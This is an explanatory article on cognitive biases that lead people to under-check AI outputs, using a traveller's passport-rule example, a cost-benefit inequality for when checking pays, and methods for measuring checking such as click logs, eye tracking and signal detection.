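# Cognitive biases that reduce human checking of AI outputs

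## What checking an AI output involves and how it fails

Checking, or verification, means any step a person takes to find out whether an output is right before accepting it, such as opening a source, testing code or redoing a calculation. People are often the last check on what an AI system produces, because a chatbot's answer usually goes straight to its reader, and any reviewer an organisation adds is also a person. Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, can lead readers and reviewers to check less than the risk warrants. Three biases may plausibly have this effect with AI outputs: optimism about newer systems, hindsight bias after a plausible explanation, and status-quo bias with tools that have become routine.

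A traveller whose passport will have four months left on arrival searches online for how much validity the destination requires. Above the ordinary results is an AI summary, a short answer that a language model has put together from web pages, with links to a few of them. The figure in the summary is three months, but the consulate's website, one of the linked pages, gives six. The traveller can book the flight now or open the link first.

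In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. Opening the cited sources is much less common. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) analysed browsing from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not. According to Slashdot's digest of the research, the sample was 900 US adults, who clicked on a source inside the summary in just 1% of visits. More clicking would have revealed some unsupported claims. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) describes an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the sources cited. An unsupported claim can still be true, and many searches are too trivial to check, so these figures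 do not measure how often summaries are wrong or how often users are negligent.

### The four steps of a check

To catch the error, the traveller normally has to notice that something may be wrong, decide to check, carry out the check, and act on the result.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, describes two ways that people start to notice a possible error. The answer may look odd because it is implausible or contradicts what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that certain kinds of answers, such as figures, policy rules and citations, tend to be wrong, and be wary even of one that looks fine. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who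 gave a relevant answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that a hard-to-spot error never triggers this kind of check. For example, a three-month rule looks as sensible as a six-month rule. People who check everything avoid this problem because they don't need to be suspicious first, and 13% in the same survey said they always check.

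People who doubt an AI output do not always check it. Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses to 77 people, and Blanchard and colleagues note that one trait of the most over-reliant users was accepting false material despite hesitating over it. Not checking can also be a deliberate choice, and sometimes a good one. Some people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they use to be quick, and others said they use AI for nothing important enough to check. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) had the rule of checking more when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer looked more illogical.

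The next step, the check itself, can fail even when the right page is open. The traveller has to find the line about validity on arrival for the right nationality and compare it with the summary. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an article on software that helps clinicians prescribe, describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people call up enough information to show that the software is wrong but make the error anyway. Looking does generally help, since the same article cites human-factors research in which more verification was associated with fewer errors of following wrong advice.

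Last, the traveller has to act on the six-month figure by renewing the passport or changing the trip. Someone who reads the consulate's page may still decide that the AI summary is probably more up to date and book anyway. Noticing, deciding and checking then make no difference.

Blanchard and colleagues similarly separate skepticism, verification and reliance, and they split verification into attempts and successes. They report that nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, meaning whether the answer affected the person's decision, while few measured skepticism or verification directly. This limits what much of the evidence can prove. An observer who sees only the flight booking knows that checking failed at some step, but not whether the traveller never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, misread the consulate's page, or understood the page and followed the AI anyway.

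### Terms for the ways checking fails

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants and to neglect other information. For example, a traveller might rely on an AI's summary even with the consulate's page open in another tab.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate and the stakes justify. A single failure to check is not enough to establish it. A travel agent is complacent if she looks up entry rules all day in AI summaries that are often wrong and opens a source only about once a week. The same habit would not be complacent if the summaries were almost never wrong and a mistake did clients no harm.

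A *commission error* is acting on an incorrect automated output, as the traveller does by booking based on the three-month figure. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the destination also requires a visa, but the summary doesn't mention it and the traveller doesn't think to check. Checking AI text claim by claim can miss omission errors, because every claim in the summary could be correct even though the visa requirement is missing.

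*Over-reliance* is accepting outputs that are wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting outputs that are right. It would have been under-reliance if the summary had correctly given six months and the traveller had ignored it because a friend was sure that three was enough. Any assessment should measure both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has no over-reliance but is no use as a checker.

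### Where the concepts come from

These ideas predate language models by decades and come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly in control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". One reason is that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. (Psychologists call the fall in detection of rare events over time the vigilance decrement.) Another is that the computer processes more factors, and faster, than the operator can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a written log is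 a classic way to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Not all of this applies to the traveller, who can take as long as necessary and can open the source with one click. The point about vigilance applies more to a reviewer who reads AI drafts for hours than to someone doing a single search. The point about judging only whether a result looks acceptable applies to both.

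Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier established the experimental basis for automation bias in research for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on that research, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

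On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while people without it missed 0.18 of the same six. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one person followed none. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, but still followed most of its wrong directives. These results suggest that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measurements of checking.

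The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Its users made about eleven more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious each missed event is. A pilot would consider some events more serious than others, but the simulator scored them all equally.

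Skitka defined a commission error broadly, to cover both people who follow a directive without verifying it and people who follow it despite contrary information. Some later definitions are narrower. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the term to clinicians who follow incorrect AI advice despite having contradictory clinical information, which would exclude the traveller who never opened the consulate's page. The broad definition is better suited to studying checking, but it combines failing to decide on a check with failing to act on its result. Skitka recognized this problem and ran further studies, using written scenarios, to find out whether people never look for the other information or look at it and discount it.

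In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four kinds. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance on it, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by too many false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and it can cause both misuse and disuse. Abuse can also lead to poor checking without any cognitive bias. If a manager gives one employee four hundred AI-drafted letters to approve in a day, the employee will approve most of them with little checking because there are too many to read carefully.

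The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The report was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. It also reports that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

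### Three candidate causes

Automation bias is the name of a pattern of behaviour, so it does not explain why the traveller books without opening the link. Possible causes include optimism about newer systems, hindsight bias, status-quo bias, haste, fatigue, overwork and a reasonable judgement that the tool is good enough. These can all look the same to an observer, but they act at different points in the checking process.

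Optimism about newer systems means expecting a system to be more accurate than the evidence supports because it is new or described as advanced. Newer systems often are more accurate, so only the unsupported part of the expectation counts as bias. This optimism mainly affects the decision to check. A traveller who has heard that the search engine now runs on a much better model will think an error less likely and see less reason to open the link. It can also make errors harder to notice, since a reader who expects few errors looks for few. Marketing can strengthen the expectation. Blanchard and colleagues warn that when an organisation advertises its AI tool as dependable, people may assume that somebody has already done the checking. Newness can also make people more cautious, and some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed gave it as a reason not to trust the technology yet.

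Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge, after learning an answer, that it was more obvious or predictable than it was beforehand. It can keep people from noticing that an answer needs checking. Suppose the summary adds that three months comfortably covers a normal tourist stay. The traveller now feels they could have guessed the rule, so they never have the doubt that might have led them to check it. Hindsight bias can also affect the check itself, if the traveller rereads the explanation instead of opening the source. Blanchard and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who vetted AI answers with the help of AI-written explanations relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting the wrong ones. Neither is evidence of hindsight bias specifically, because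 an explanation can simply persuade people. To show hindsight bias, a researcher would need evidence that people who have seen an answer overestimate how predictable it was beforehand.

Status-quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement or default because it is the current one. It affects the decision to check, because someone in the habit of reading the summary and moving on needs a reason to open a link. It also affects how the traveller responds to what a check finds, because the three-month figure is already in the travel plan and replacing it takes effort. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatic systems effectively once these have worked acceptably for a long time, and one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described checking at first and then growing more trusting with extended use. But a long run of good answers is also evidence, and someone who checks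 less because of it may be reasoning well. The case for calling it a bias is stronger when the habit survives a change that should prompt more checking, as when the traveller has relied on AI summaries for years for restaurant opening hours and now treats a border rule the same way.

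## When a check is worth its cost, and how each bias distorts the decision

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good tool find nothing wrong. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output contains a mistake that matters, d is the chance that a check finds the mistake, L is the loss if the mistake gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

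Suppose the traveller's flight costs $500 and is non-refundable. The traveller thinks there is a 5% chance that the three-month figure is wrong. Finding the rule for the right nationality on the consulate's website takes 15 minutes, which the traveller values at $10. The traveller also has a 20% chance of misreading the page, so d is 0.8. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × $500, or $20. That is twice the cost, so the traveller should check.

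Comparing the two choices directly gives the same answer. Booking straight away has an expected loss of $25, or 5% of the fare. Checking first costs $10 and leaves an expected loss of $5 from mistakes the traveller would overlook, for a total of $15.

The break-even value of p is c ÷ (d × L), here 10 ÷ 400, or 2.5%. Below that, the traveller does better to book without checking. The break-even value rises as the stakes fall. If the question were a restaurant's opening hours and a wrong answer wasted $20 of the traveller's time, a $10 check would be worthwhile only if the answer had more than a 62.5% chance of being wrong. Someone who checks border rules but never opening hours may therefore be applying the same rule to both.

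The inequality leaves out false alarms. A traveller who misreads the consulate's page might pay $100 to renew a passport that was fine. If that happens in 2% of the cases where the summary is right, it adds $1.90 to the average cost of a check. The extra $1.90 doesn't change the traveller's decision, but false alarms could change the decision for a reviewer who often "corrects" things that were right.

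### Whether people weigh checks this way

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar framework, taken from behavioural economics. In this framework, people weigh effort against reward, often unconsciously, and then either rely on the AI or engage with the task, by verifying the AI's answer or by ignoring it and doing the work alone. An explanation encourages verification only if it makes verifying much easier than the alternatives. This could explain why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in food from a photo, and going through the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as making the estimate themselves.

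In five studies testing this idea, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one, but explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

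Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable product of human cognition. They measured how often people accepted wrong answers, so the claim that people checked more is an inference, though a reasonable one. The evidence on payment is also mixed, since *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of a bonus in an annotation task.

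A person can decide strategically whether to check an AI output and still make the wrong decision because their estimate of c, L or p is biased. The maze studies varied effort and reward, which correspond to c and L, but the researchers note that they did not explore trust, which would affect p.

### The three biases in the same numbers

**Optimism about newer systems** makes people underestimate p. Suppose the traveller hears that the search engine now runs on a much better model, and so puts the chance of a mistake at 2% when it is still 5%. Checking then seems to be worth $8, less than its $10 cost, so the traveller books without opening the link. The traveller's only error is the 2% estimate. If a hundred travellers did the same, they would save $1,000 worth of time, but about five would lose their fares. Checking would have saved four of those fares, worth $2,000.

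**Status-quo bias** can inflate the cost of a check without distorting p. This time the traveller correctly believes that the chance of a mistake is 5% and that a check is worth $20. But they have always booked straight from the summary, and breaking that routine feels like an extra $12 cost. The check now seems to cost $22, so they skip it.

Some costs of changing a routine are real and belong in c, such as the hours someone spends learning to use a new database before they can check anything. One way to tell whether the $12 is real is to imagine that the traveller's browser had always opened the consulate's page next to the summary. If they wouldn't pay $12 to make it stop, the $12 comes from what they are used to rather than from the check.

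Optimism and status-quo bias should also respond differently to information. Telling the optimistic traveller that the error rate is 5% should be enough to make them check. Telling the traveller with the routine would not change what they do, because they already believe the rate is 5%.

**Hindsight bias** can lower the believed p after the traveller reads an explanation. A plausible explanation is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weak evidence if wrong answers come with plausible explanations nearly as often. Suppose such explanations accompany 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an answer with a plausible explanation is wrong:

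(0.05 × 0.85) ÷ (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. About 43 of the wrong answers and 903 of the right ones come with a plausible explanation, so a reader who sees one should lower p, the probability that the answer is wrong, from 5% to about 4.5%. The check is still worth $18.

Now suppose the traveller reads that three months comfortably covers a normal tourist stay, feels that this was obvious all along, and drops p to 1%. The check then seems to be worth only $4. That drop would be justified only if plausible explanations accompanied about 18% of wrong answers. Even a drop to the break-even of 2.5% would require a figure of about 46%. The traveller has in effect counted the same evidence twice, because the feeling of having known the rule came from reading the answer but seems like independent support from memory.

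An expert might be right to relax more. If a consular officer would find the explanations implausible for 60% of wrong answers, a plausible explanation should lower the officer's p to about 2.2%, and skipping the check would be sensible.

If hindsight bias leads the traveller to reread the explanation instead of opening the source, d might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and the check would prevent only $2.50 of expected loss.

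### When checking rarely is the right policy

If the new model really has cut the error rate to 2%, the traveller is right to skip the check, because it would cost $10 to prevent an expected loss of $8. The optimistic traveller also skips the check, so distinguishing good judgement from bias requires knowing the true error rate.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, criticized research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed failure is not enough to show that an operator was complacent. An operator with several instruments to watch has to divide attention among them, and the best division gives little to an instrument that almost never goes wrong. Even an operator who follows the best schedule will miss some failures that occur between looks. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and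 then show that the operator looked less often.

Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. Designers have a lot of control over c and d. Checking takes much longer when a link opens a forty-page document than when it opens the relevant sentence. If few people follow links to long documents, the design may be more to blame than the people.

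Judging decisions by their outcomes makes the problem worse. Of a hundred travellers who rightly skip the check at a 2% error rate, about two will lose $500. Someone who reviews only those two cases will see that the right answer was one click away on a consulate page, and may conclude that the travellers were careless. That conclusion could be hindsight bias, because the reviewer knows which two summaries were wrong and the travellers did not.

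*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to set a proper benchmark for monitoring. The model assigns a cost to each way that people in a flight simulation can divide their attention when one of several tasks is automated, and identifies the one with the lowest cost. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this optimum, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the traveller's inequality a lower error rate always makes checking less worthwhile. The optimal strategy therefore depends on the model, and a researcher who calls people complacent has to defend the benchmark as well as the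 measurements.

The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the full loss. A travel agent's employee who gets the passport rule wrong costs the client $500, but may suffer only $100 worth of trouble. The check is worth $20 to the client but only $4 to the employee, who may therefore skip it. The employee then checks less than the stakes call for because of an incentive, not an error of judgement.

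In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones recommends replacing the label "complacency" with a distinction between failing to perceive a risk and perceiving it but tolerating it. In the inequality, someone who fails to perceive a risk is mostly setting p too low, while tolerance depends on how much the person cares about L. The two need different remedies, because better information about error rates would not help an employee who already knows the risk and tolerates it.

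The objection is right about what a researcher has to prove, but it doesn't show that people check as often as they should. The proof is also difficult for an AI tool in everyday use, because the true p is rarely known and can differ greatly between a simple question and an obscure one. Experiments can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors.

### Why mistaken beliefs persist

Experience can correct a mistaken p if users find out about the mistakes they missed. The traveller will find out about the six-month rule at the airport, but many users never get such feedback. Suppose an analyst uses an AI tool to summarise 100 reports and sends the summaries to colleagues. The analyst believes that 2% of the summaries contain a serious mistake, but the true figure is 5%. Checking is worthwhile only above 2.5%, so the analyst checks none of them. If one mistake in ten comes to light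 anyway, perhaps because a colleague knows the subject, the analyst will hear about an average of half a mistake per 100 summaries, and most of the time will hear about none. Even the 2% estimate will then seem too high to the analyst.

An analyst who first believes that 10% of the summaries are wrong will check them all, find about four mistakes, and lower the estimate. So among people who keep using a tool, too much optimism should last longer than too much pessimism. People who give up on a tool have the opposite problem, because they won't notice if it improves. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people became more averse to algorithms after seeing them make errors, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall.

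Checking a few outputs at the start doesn't solve the problem either. With a true error rate of 5% and a d of 0.8, someone who checks ten outputs has about a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong. The respondent in Kelley and colleagues' study who checked at first and then grew more trusting could have learned very little from those early checks if there were only a few.

People make the same inference outside computing. Aerossurance quotes a British investigation of a near miss between a train and track workers at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. The team had walked back from the work site once that day with trains still running and nothing had happened, so they assumed it would be fine to do it again after lunch. One safe walk is very weak evidence that the practice is safe, because even a reckless walk would usually end without an accident.

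A check therefore also gives information about the error rate, a benefit that the inequality leaves out. This can justify some checks that individually cost more than they save. If the analyst checked one summary in twenty, at $10 per check, the average cost would be only 50 cents per summary. The analyst would learn slowly, but would have a chance of noticing if the tool got worse. The information is most valuable when a tool is new or has just changed, because the user knows least about it then. This is also when optimism about newer systems does the most damage.

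### Rival accounts of the cause

Researchers disagree about why people make bad decisions about when to check an AI's output. Three common explanations are that people save mental effort, that they have limited attention, and that they defer to the system.

According to the effort account, people dislike hard thinking and do only as much as they need for an acceptable result. They should therefore check more when checking gets easier or when being right is rewarded more, and the maze studies fit this well. The account does not require any mistaken belief about the AI, since someone might know that a summary is unreliable and still not feel like reading the source.

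Limited attention can cause failures even when people are willing to make the effort. An operator with four other tasks may not check the automated one, and Innes-Jones reads past research as showing that complacency effects are most likely when the automation seems very reliable and the other demands on the operator are high. Attention can also fail during the check, which lowers d. A simple wish to save effort doesn't easily explain the "looking-but-not-seeing" of prescribing clinicians, because they had already looked, so paying them more for correct prescriptions might not have helped much.

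Deference means accepting an answer because of where it comes from. A person may assume that the system knows better, or may not want to contradict a tool that the boss chose. Deference can lower p before a check, and it can also lead someone to discard what the check found. A researcher could test for deference by keeping the answer the same and changing only what people believe about its source. On the effort account, changing that belief should make little difference unless it also changes how likely people think a mistake is.

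These explanations can all be partly true, and a framework from survey research combines them. At statistical agencies, clerks assign a category code to each written answer, such as a person's description of their job, and other clerks verify the codes. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the original code and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, the verifier codes the answer from scratch, and the agency compares the two codes. Someone who reads an AI's answer and then decides whether to accept it is doing dependent verification.

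Many errors can survive verification. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that about 13.5% of occupation codes in the 1970 Swedish census were still wrong after verification, and almost 8% in 1975. Some of these may have been matters of judgement, because the expert coders who supplied the "true" codes for 1970 sometimes coded the same description differently the second time. The figures also don't show how many of the wrong codes a verifier had looked at and passed.

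Beck and colleagues apply to AI suggestions four principles that Lyberg and others set out in 2012 to explain why an existing answer sways a verifier:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without evaluating it thoroughly.
- They use shortcuts instead of assessing each case. For example, they may judge a whole series of suggestions by the first few.
- Liking, familiarity or the apparent competence of a source can override their reasoning.
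- They expect a system to behave logically and not randomly, so they assume there is a good reason for a suggestion even when it is a mistake.

The principle about expecting logic seems especially relevant to language models, which can answer a difficult question correctly and then get an easier one wrong. Someone who assumes that a model able to answer hard questions can also answer easy ones would not think to check the easy answers. But Beck and colleagues derived no hypothesis from this principle for their annotation experiment, because an uncorrected error does not show whether the person had assumed a logical pattern.

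Independent verification avoids the influence of the existing answer, but it costs more. Suppose the traveller could raise d from 0.8 to 0.95 by spending $25 to research the entry rules before looking at the summary. The expected benefit would be $23.75, so this check would not be worth making, while the ordinary $10 check still would be. If the trip were worth $5,000, independent research would be the better choice, with an expected net gain of $212.50 against $190 for the ordinary check.

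### Arguments about AI developers

The people who build AI systems also have to decide how much to check them. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, review the literature on biases that might affect developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They chose the biases partly for their perceived relevance. They argue that findings from other settings apply to AI, but they did not take any measurements of developers.

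The claim most relevant to checking is about the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's control over a situation. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that developers might think their systems are more predictable or more responsive to instructions than they are, and so run too few evaluations. They add that developers who are racing competitors may be especially prone to this, because the illusion seems to be stronger in stressful and competitive environments. Their evidence for this is research that linked the illusion to poor performance in financial trading, and software teams may be different.

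Roy-Stang and Davies also discuss restraint bias, which is overestimating one's own self-control. A worker who is sure of always checking AI-generated text may keep the tool readily available, use it more, and end up checking less of what it produces. The supporting experiment was on smokers, whose inflated confidence in their self-control led them to expose themselves to more temptation. Roy-Stang and Davies also argue that hindsight bias may make a past failure seem obvious to developers, who then become overconfident about predicting the next one. They draw no general conclusion about optimism, because optimism and pessimism can coexist and vary a lot between people.

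Two other well-known effects could work in the same direction. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so a team that has worked with a system for a year might come to feel that it is safe. People also tend to stick with a failing course of action once they have put a lot into it, which could affect what a team does after a bad test result, even if the test was thorough.

If developers have these biases, the consequences could be larger than for the traveller, and the biases could be harder to correct through experience. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a fault that would do $50 million of damage. The test is worth running if the chance of the fault is above 0.4%. A team that puts the chance at 0.1% will skip it, and a team that puts it at 1% will run it. A good track record would not show which team is right. Even if the true chance were 1% for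 each release, a company would have about a 37% chance of making a hundred releases without the fault.

Roy-Stang and Davies propose an experiment to test whether people overestimate their control over AI systems. People would play an online game with several AI partners that follow their instructions at different rates, such as 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then rate how much control they had over each. Ratings well above the true figures would be evidence of an illusion of control. To find out whether the illusion reduces checking, the researchers would also have to record how often players checked what their partners had done.

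## How researchers measure checking

Counting how often people check is hard because part of every check happens in the person's head. Researchers have to record indirect evidence instead, such as a click on a source, a glance at an X-ray, a caught error or a statement of trust. More indirect measures leave more possible explanations for the result.

### Records of sources opened and tests run

Researchers measure checking most directly by logging what people do before they accept an answer, such as which links they open or whether they run the code. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or use a search panel, and the researchers logged both.

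Some participants saw a diagram of how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They searched on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they clicked fewer links, but both groups agreed with the AI about 67% of the time. A third group, who saw individual words shaded by uncertainty, agreed with the AI more often (73% of the time) but did not check significantly less. A researcher who measured only agreement would have missed the drop in checking in the diagram group and might have wrongly inferred one in the shading group.

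A log is more useful when the researcher also knows how much checking the task required. In a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey could compare the readings people opened with the readings needed to confirm the automated diagnosis. Researchers using everyday logs rarely know how much checking was needed, and the logs often don't record the checks people made.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify the messages users wrote after 368,644 chatbot answers. Asking "What is your source?" counts as checking, and proposing a correction counts as challenging. The transcripts don't record source clicks or outside browsing, so a traveller who checks an answer on a consulate's website and then asks the chatbot about hotels is classified as accepting the answer, the same as one who never checked. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?"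 counts as checking, although the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* (2026) describes a browser extension that logged 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting, pauses and switches away from the chatbot's window. But a switch could be a visit to a source or to a second chatbot. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student discussing verification described putting the problem to another AI model, which "kept giving similar answers". Researchers using a log might count that as an independent check, but two models can make the same mistake.

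People also check AI outputs in different ways. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated analyses. They started by checking what the tool had done, and when something looked off, they checked whether the result made sense. A simple count would treat these two kinds of checks as equivalent, although they can catch different mistakes.

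### Eye movements and time

Researchers can use eye tracking to measure checking that involves no clicks. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the gaze of 56 clinically trained people as they looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that told them where on the image to look. When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image an average of 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 for people without it. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the image, compared with 4.3.

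The researchers also logged whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. People without the card rejected wrong advice in 51.2% of cases. They did so after one of the logged actions in only 17.3% of cases, and without any recorded check in about a third. Some may have guessed, but others presumably just looked at the X-ray.

Gaze is also an ambiguous measure of checking. Han and colleagues point out that looking back and forth can reflect uncertainty or a difficult case. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) made no firm prediction about how many times programmers would fix their gaze on something, because broad exploration could raise the count and mental load could lower it. People can also miss what is in front of them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment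 in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and about 83% missed a gorilla image 48 times the size of the average nodule.

Time is easier to record than gaze but harder to interpret. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in time per question between their groups, even though one group searched less. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, people who had heard about system errors spent 121 seconds on one level of the available information, while the control group spent 234. But the warned group spent longer on the details at that level, 74 seconds against 48, and clicked more. Depending on the measure, the warning made people check either less or more. Each group had only about 30 people, and their times varied greatly, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

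### Planted errors and corrections

Researchers can plant known errors and count how many of those errors people catch, without watching them work. This count measures the result of checking, but someone may catch an error without checking because they already know the answer. A missed error also does not show whether the person failed to notice, decide, check or act. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often scored complacency as missed or slow detection, the shortcut that Moray and Inagaki objected to.

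When reviewers edit an AI's suggestions, researchers can calculate two error rates. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer leaves unchanged, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer changes. As with over-reliance and under-reliance, neither rate means much without the other. Both depend on a reliable answer key, which is not always available, as with Lyberg's census codes. The undercorrection rate also doesn't count edits that replace one wrong answer with another.

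### Signal detection

Researchers use signal detection theory to estimate separately how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting (the response criterion). They calculate both from how often the reviewer accepts wrong outputs and how often the reviewer rejects correct ones.

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

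| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Right outputs flagged, out of 90 | 18 | 2 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| Criterion | 0 | 1.13 |

The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is unrelated to the d in the inequality for when a check is worth making. For A, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and the criterion is 0 because the two z values cancel out. For B, z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.022) is −2.01, so d′ is 1.76 and the criterion is 1.13.

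Reviewer B can tell right from wrong about as well as reviewer A, but needs much more evidence before objecting. Counting caught errors would make A look twice as good as B. The share of correct judgements would favour B, with 92% against A's 80%, but a reviewer who never objected would get 90%, because 90% of the outputs are correct.

Which reviewer is better depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If every output stated a passport rule, a missed error might cost a $500 flight and a false alarm a $100 renewal. A's mistakes would then cost $2,800 and B's $3,200. If a missed error cost only $200, A's mistakes would cost $2,200 and B's $1,400, so B would be the better reviewer.

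Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions have no extra value of their own, it simplifies to:

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

β is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should object. With the $500 flight, β is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.7, that corresponds to a criterion of about 0.35. A therefore objects slightly too readily, and B is much too reluctant.

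Ten errors are too few for a precise score. If B had caught one more, d′ would have risen from 1.76 to 2.01. A hit rate of 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite, so researchers often add half to the count and one to the total, which turns ten catches out of ten into 10.5 ÷ 11, or 0.95. The formulas also assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which does not need that assumption and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. A scores about 0.88 on A′ and B about 0.83, which reverses their order on d′, so the small difference between them is not a reliable basis for ranking them.

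In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, giving a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. They were less sensitive than either A or B and fairly reluctant to object.

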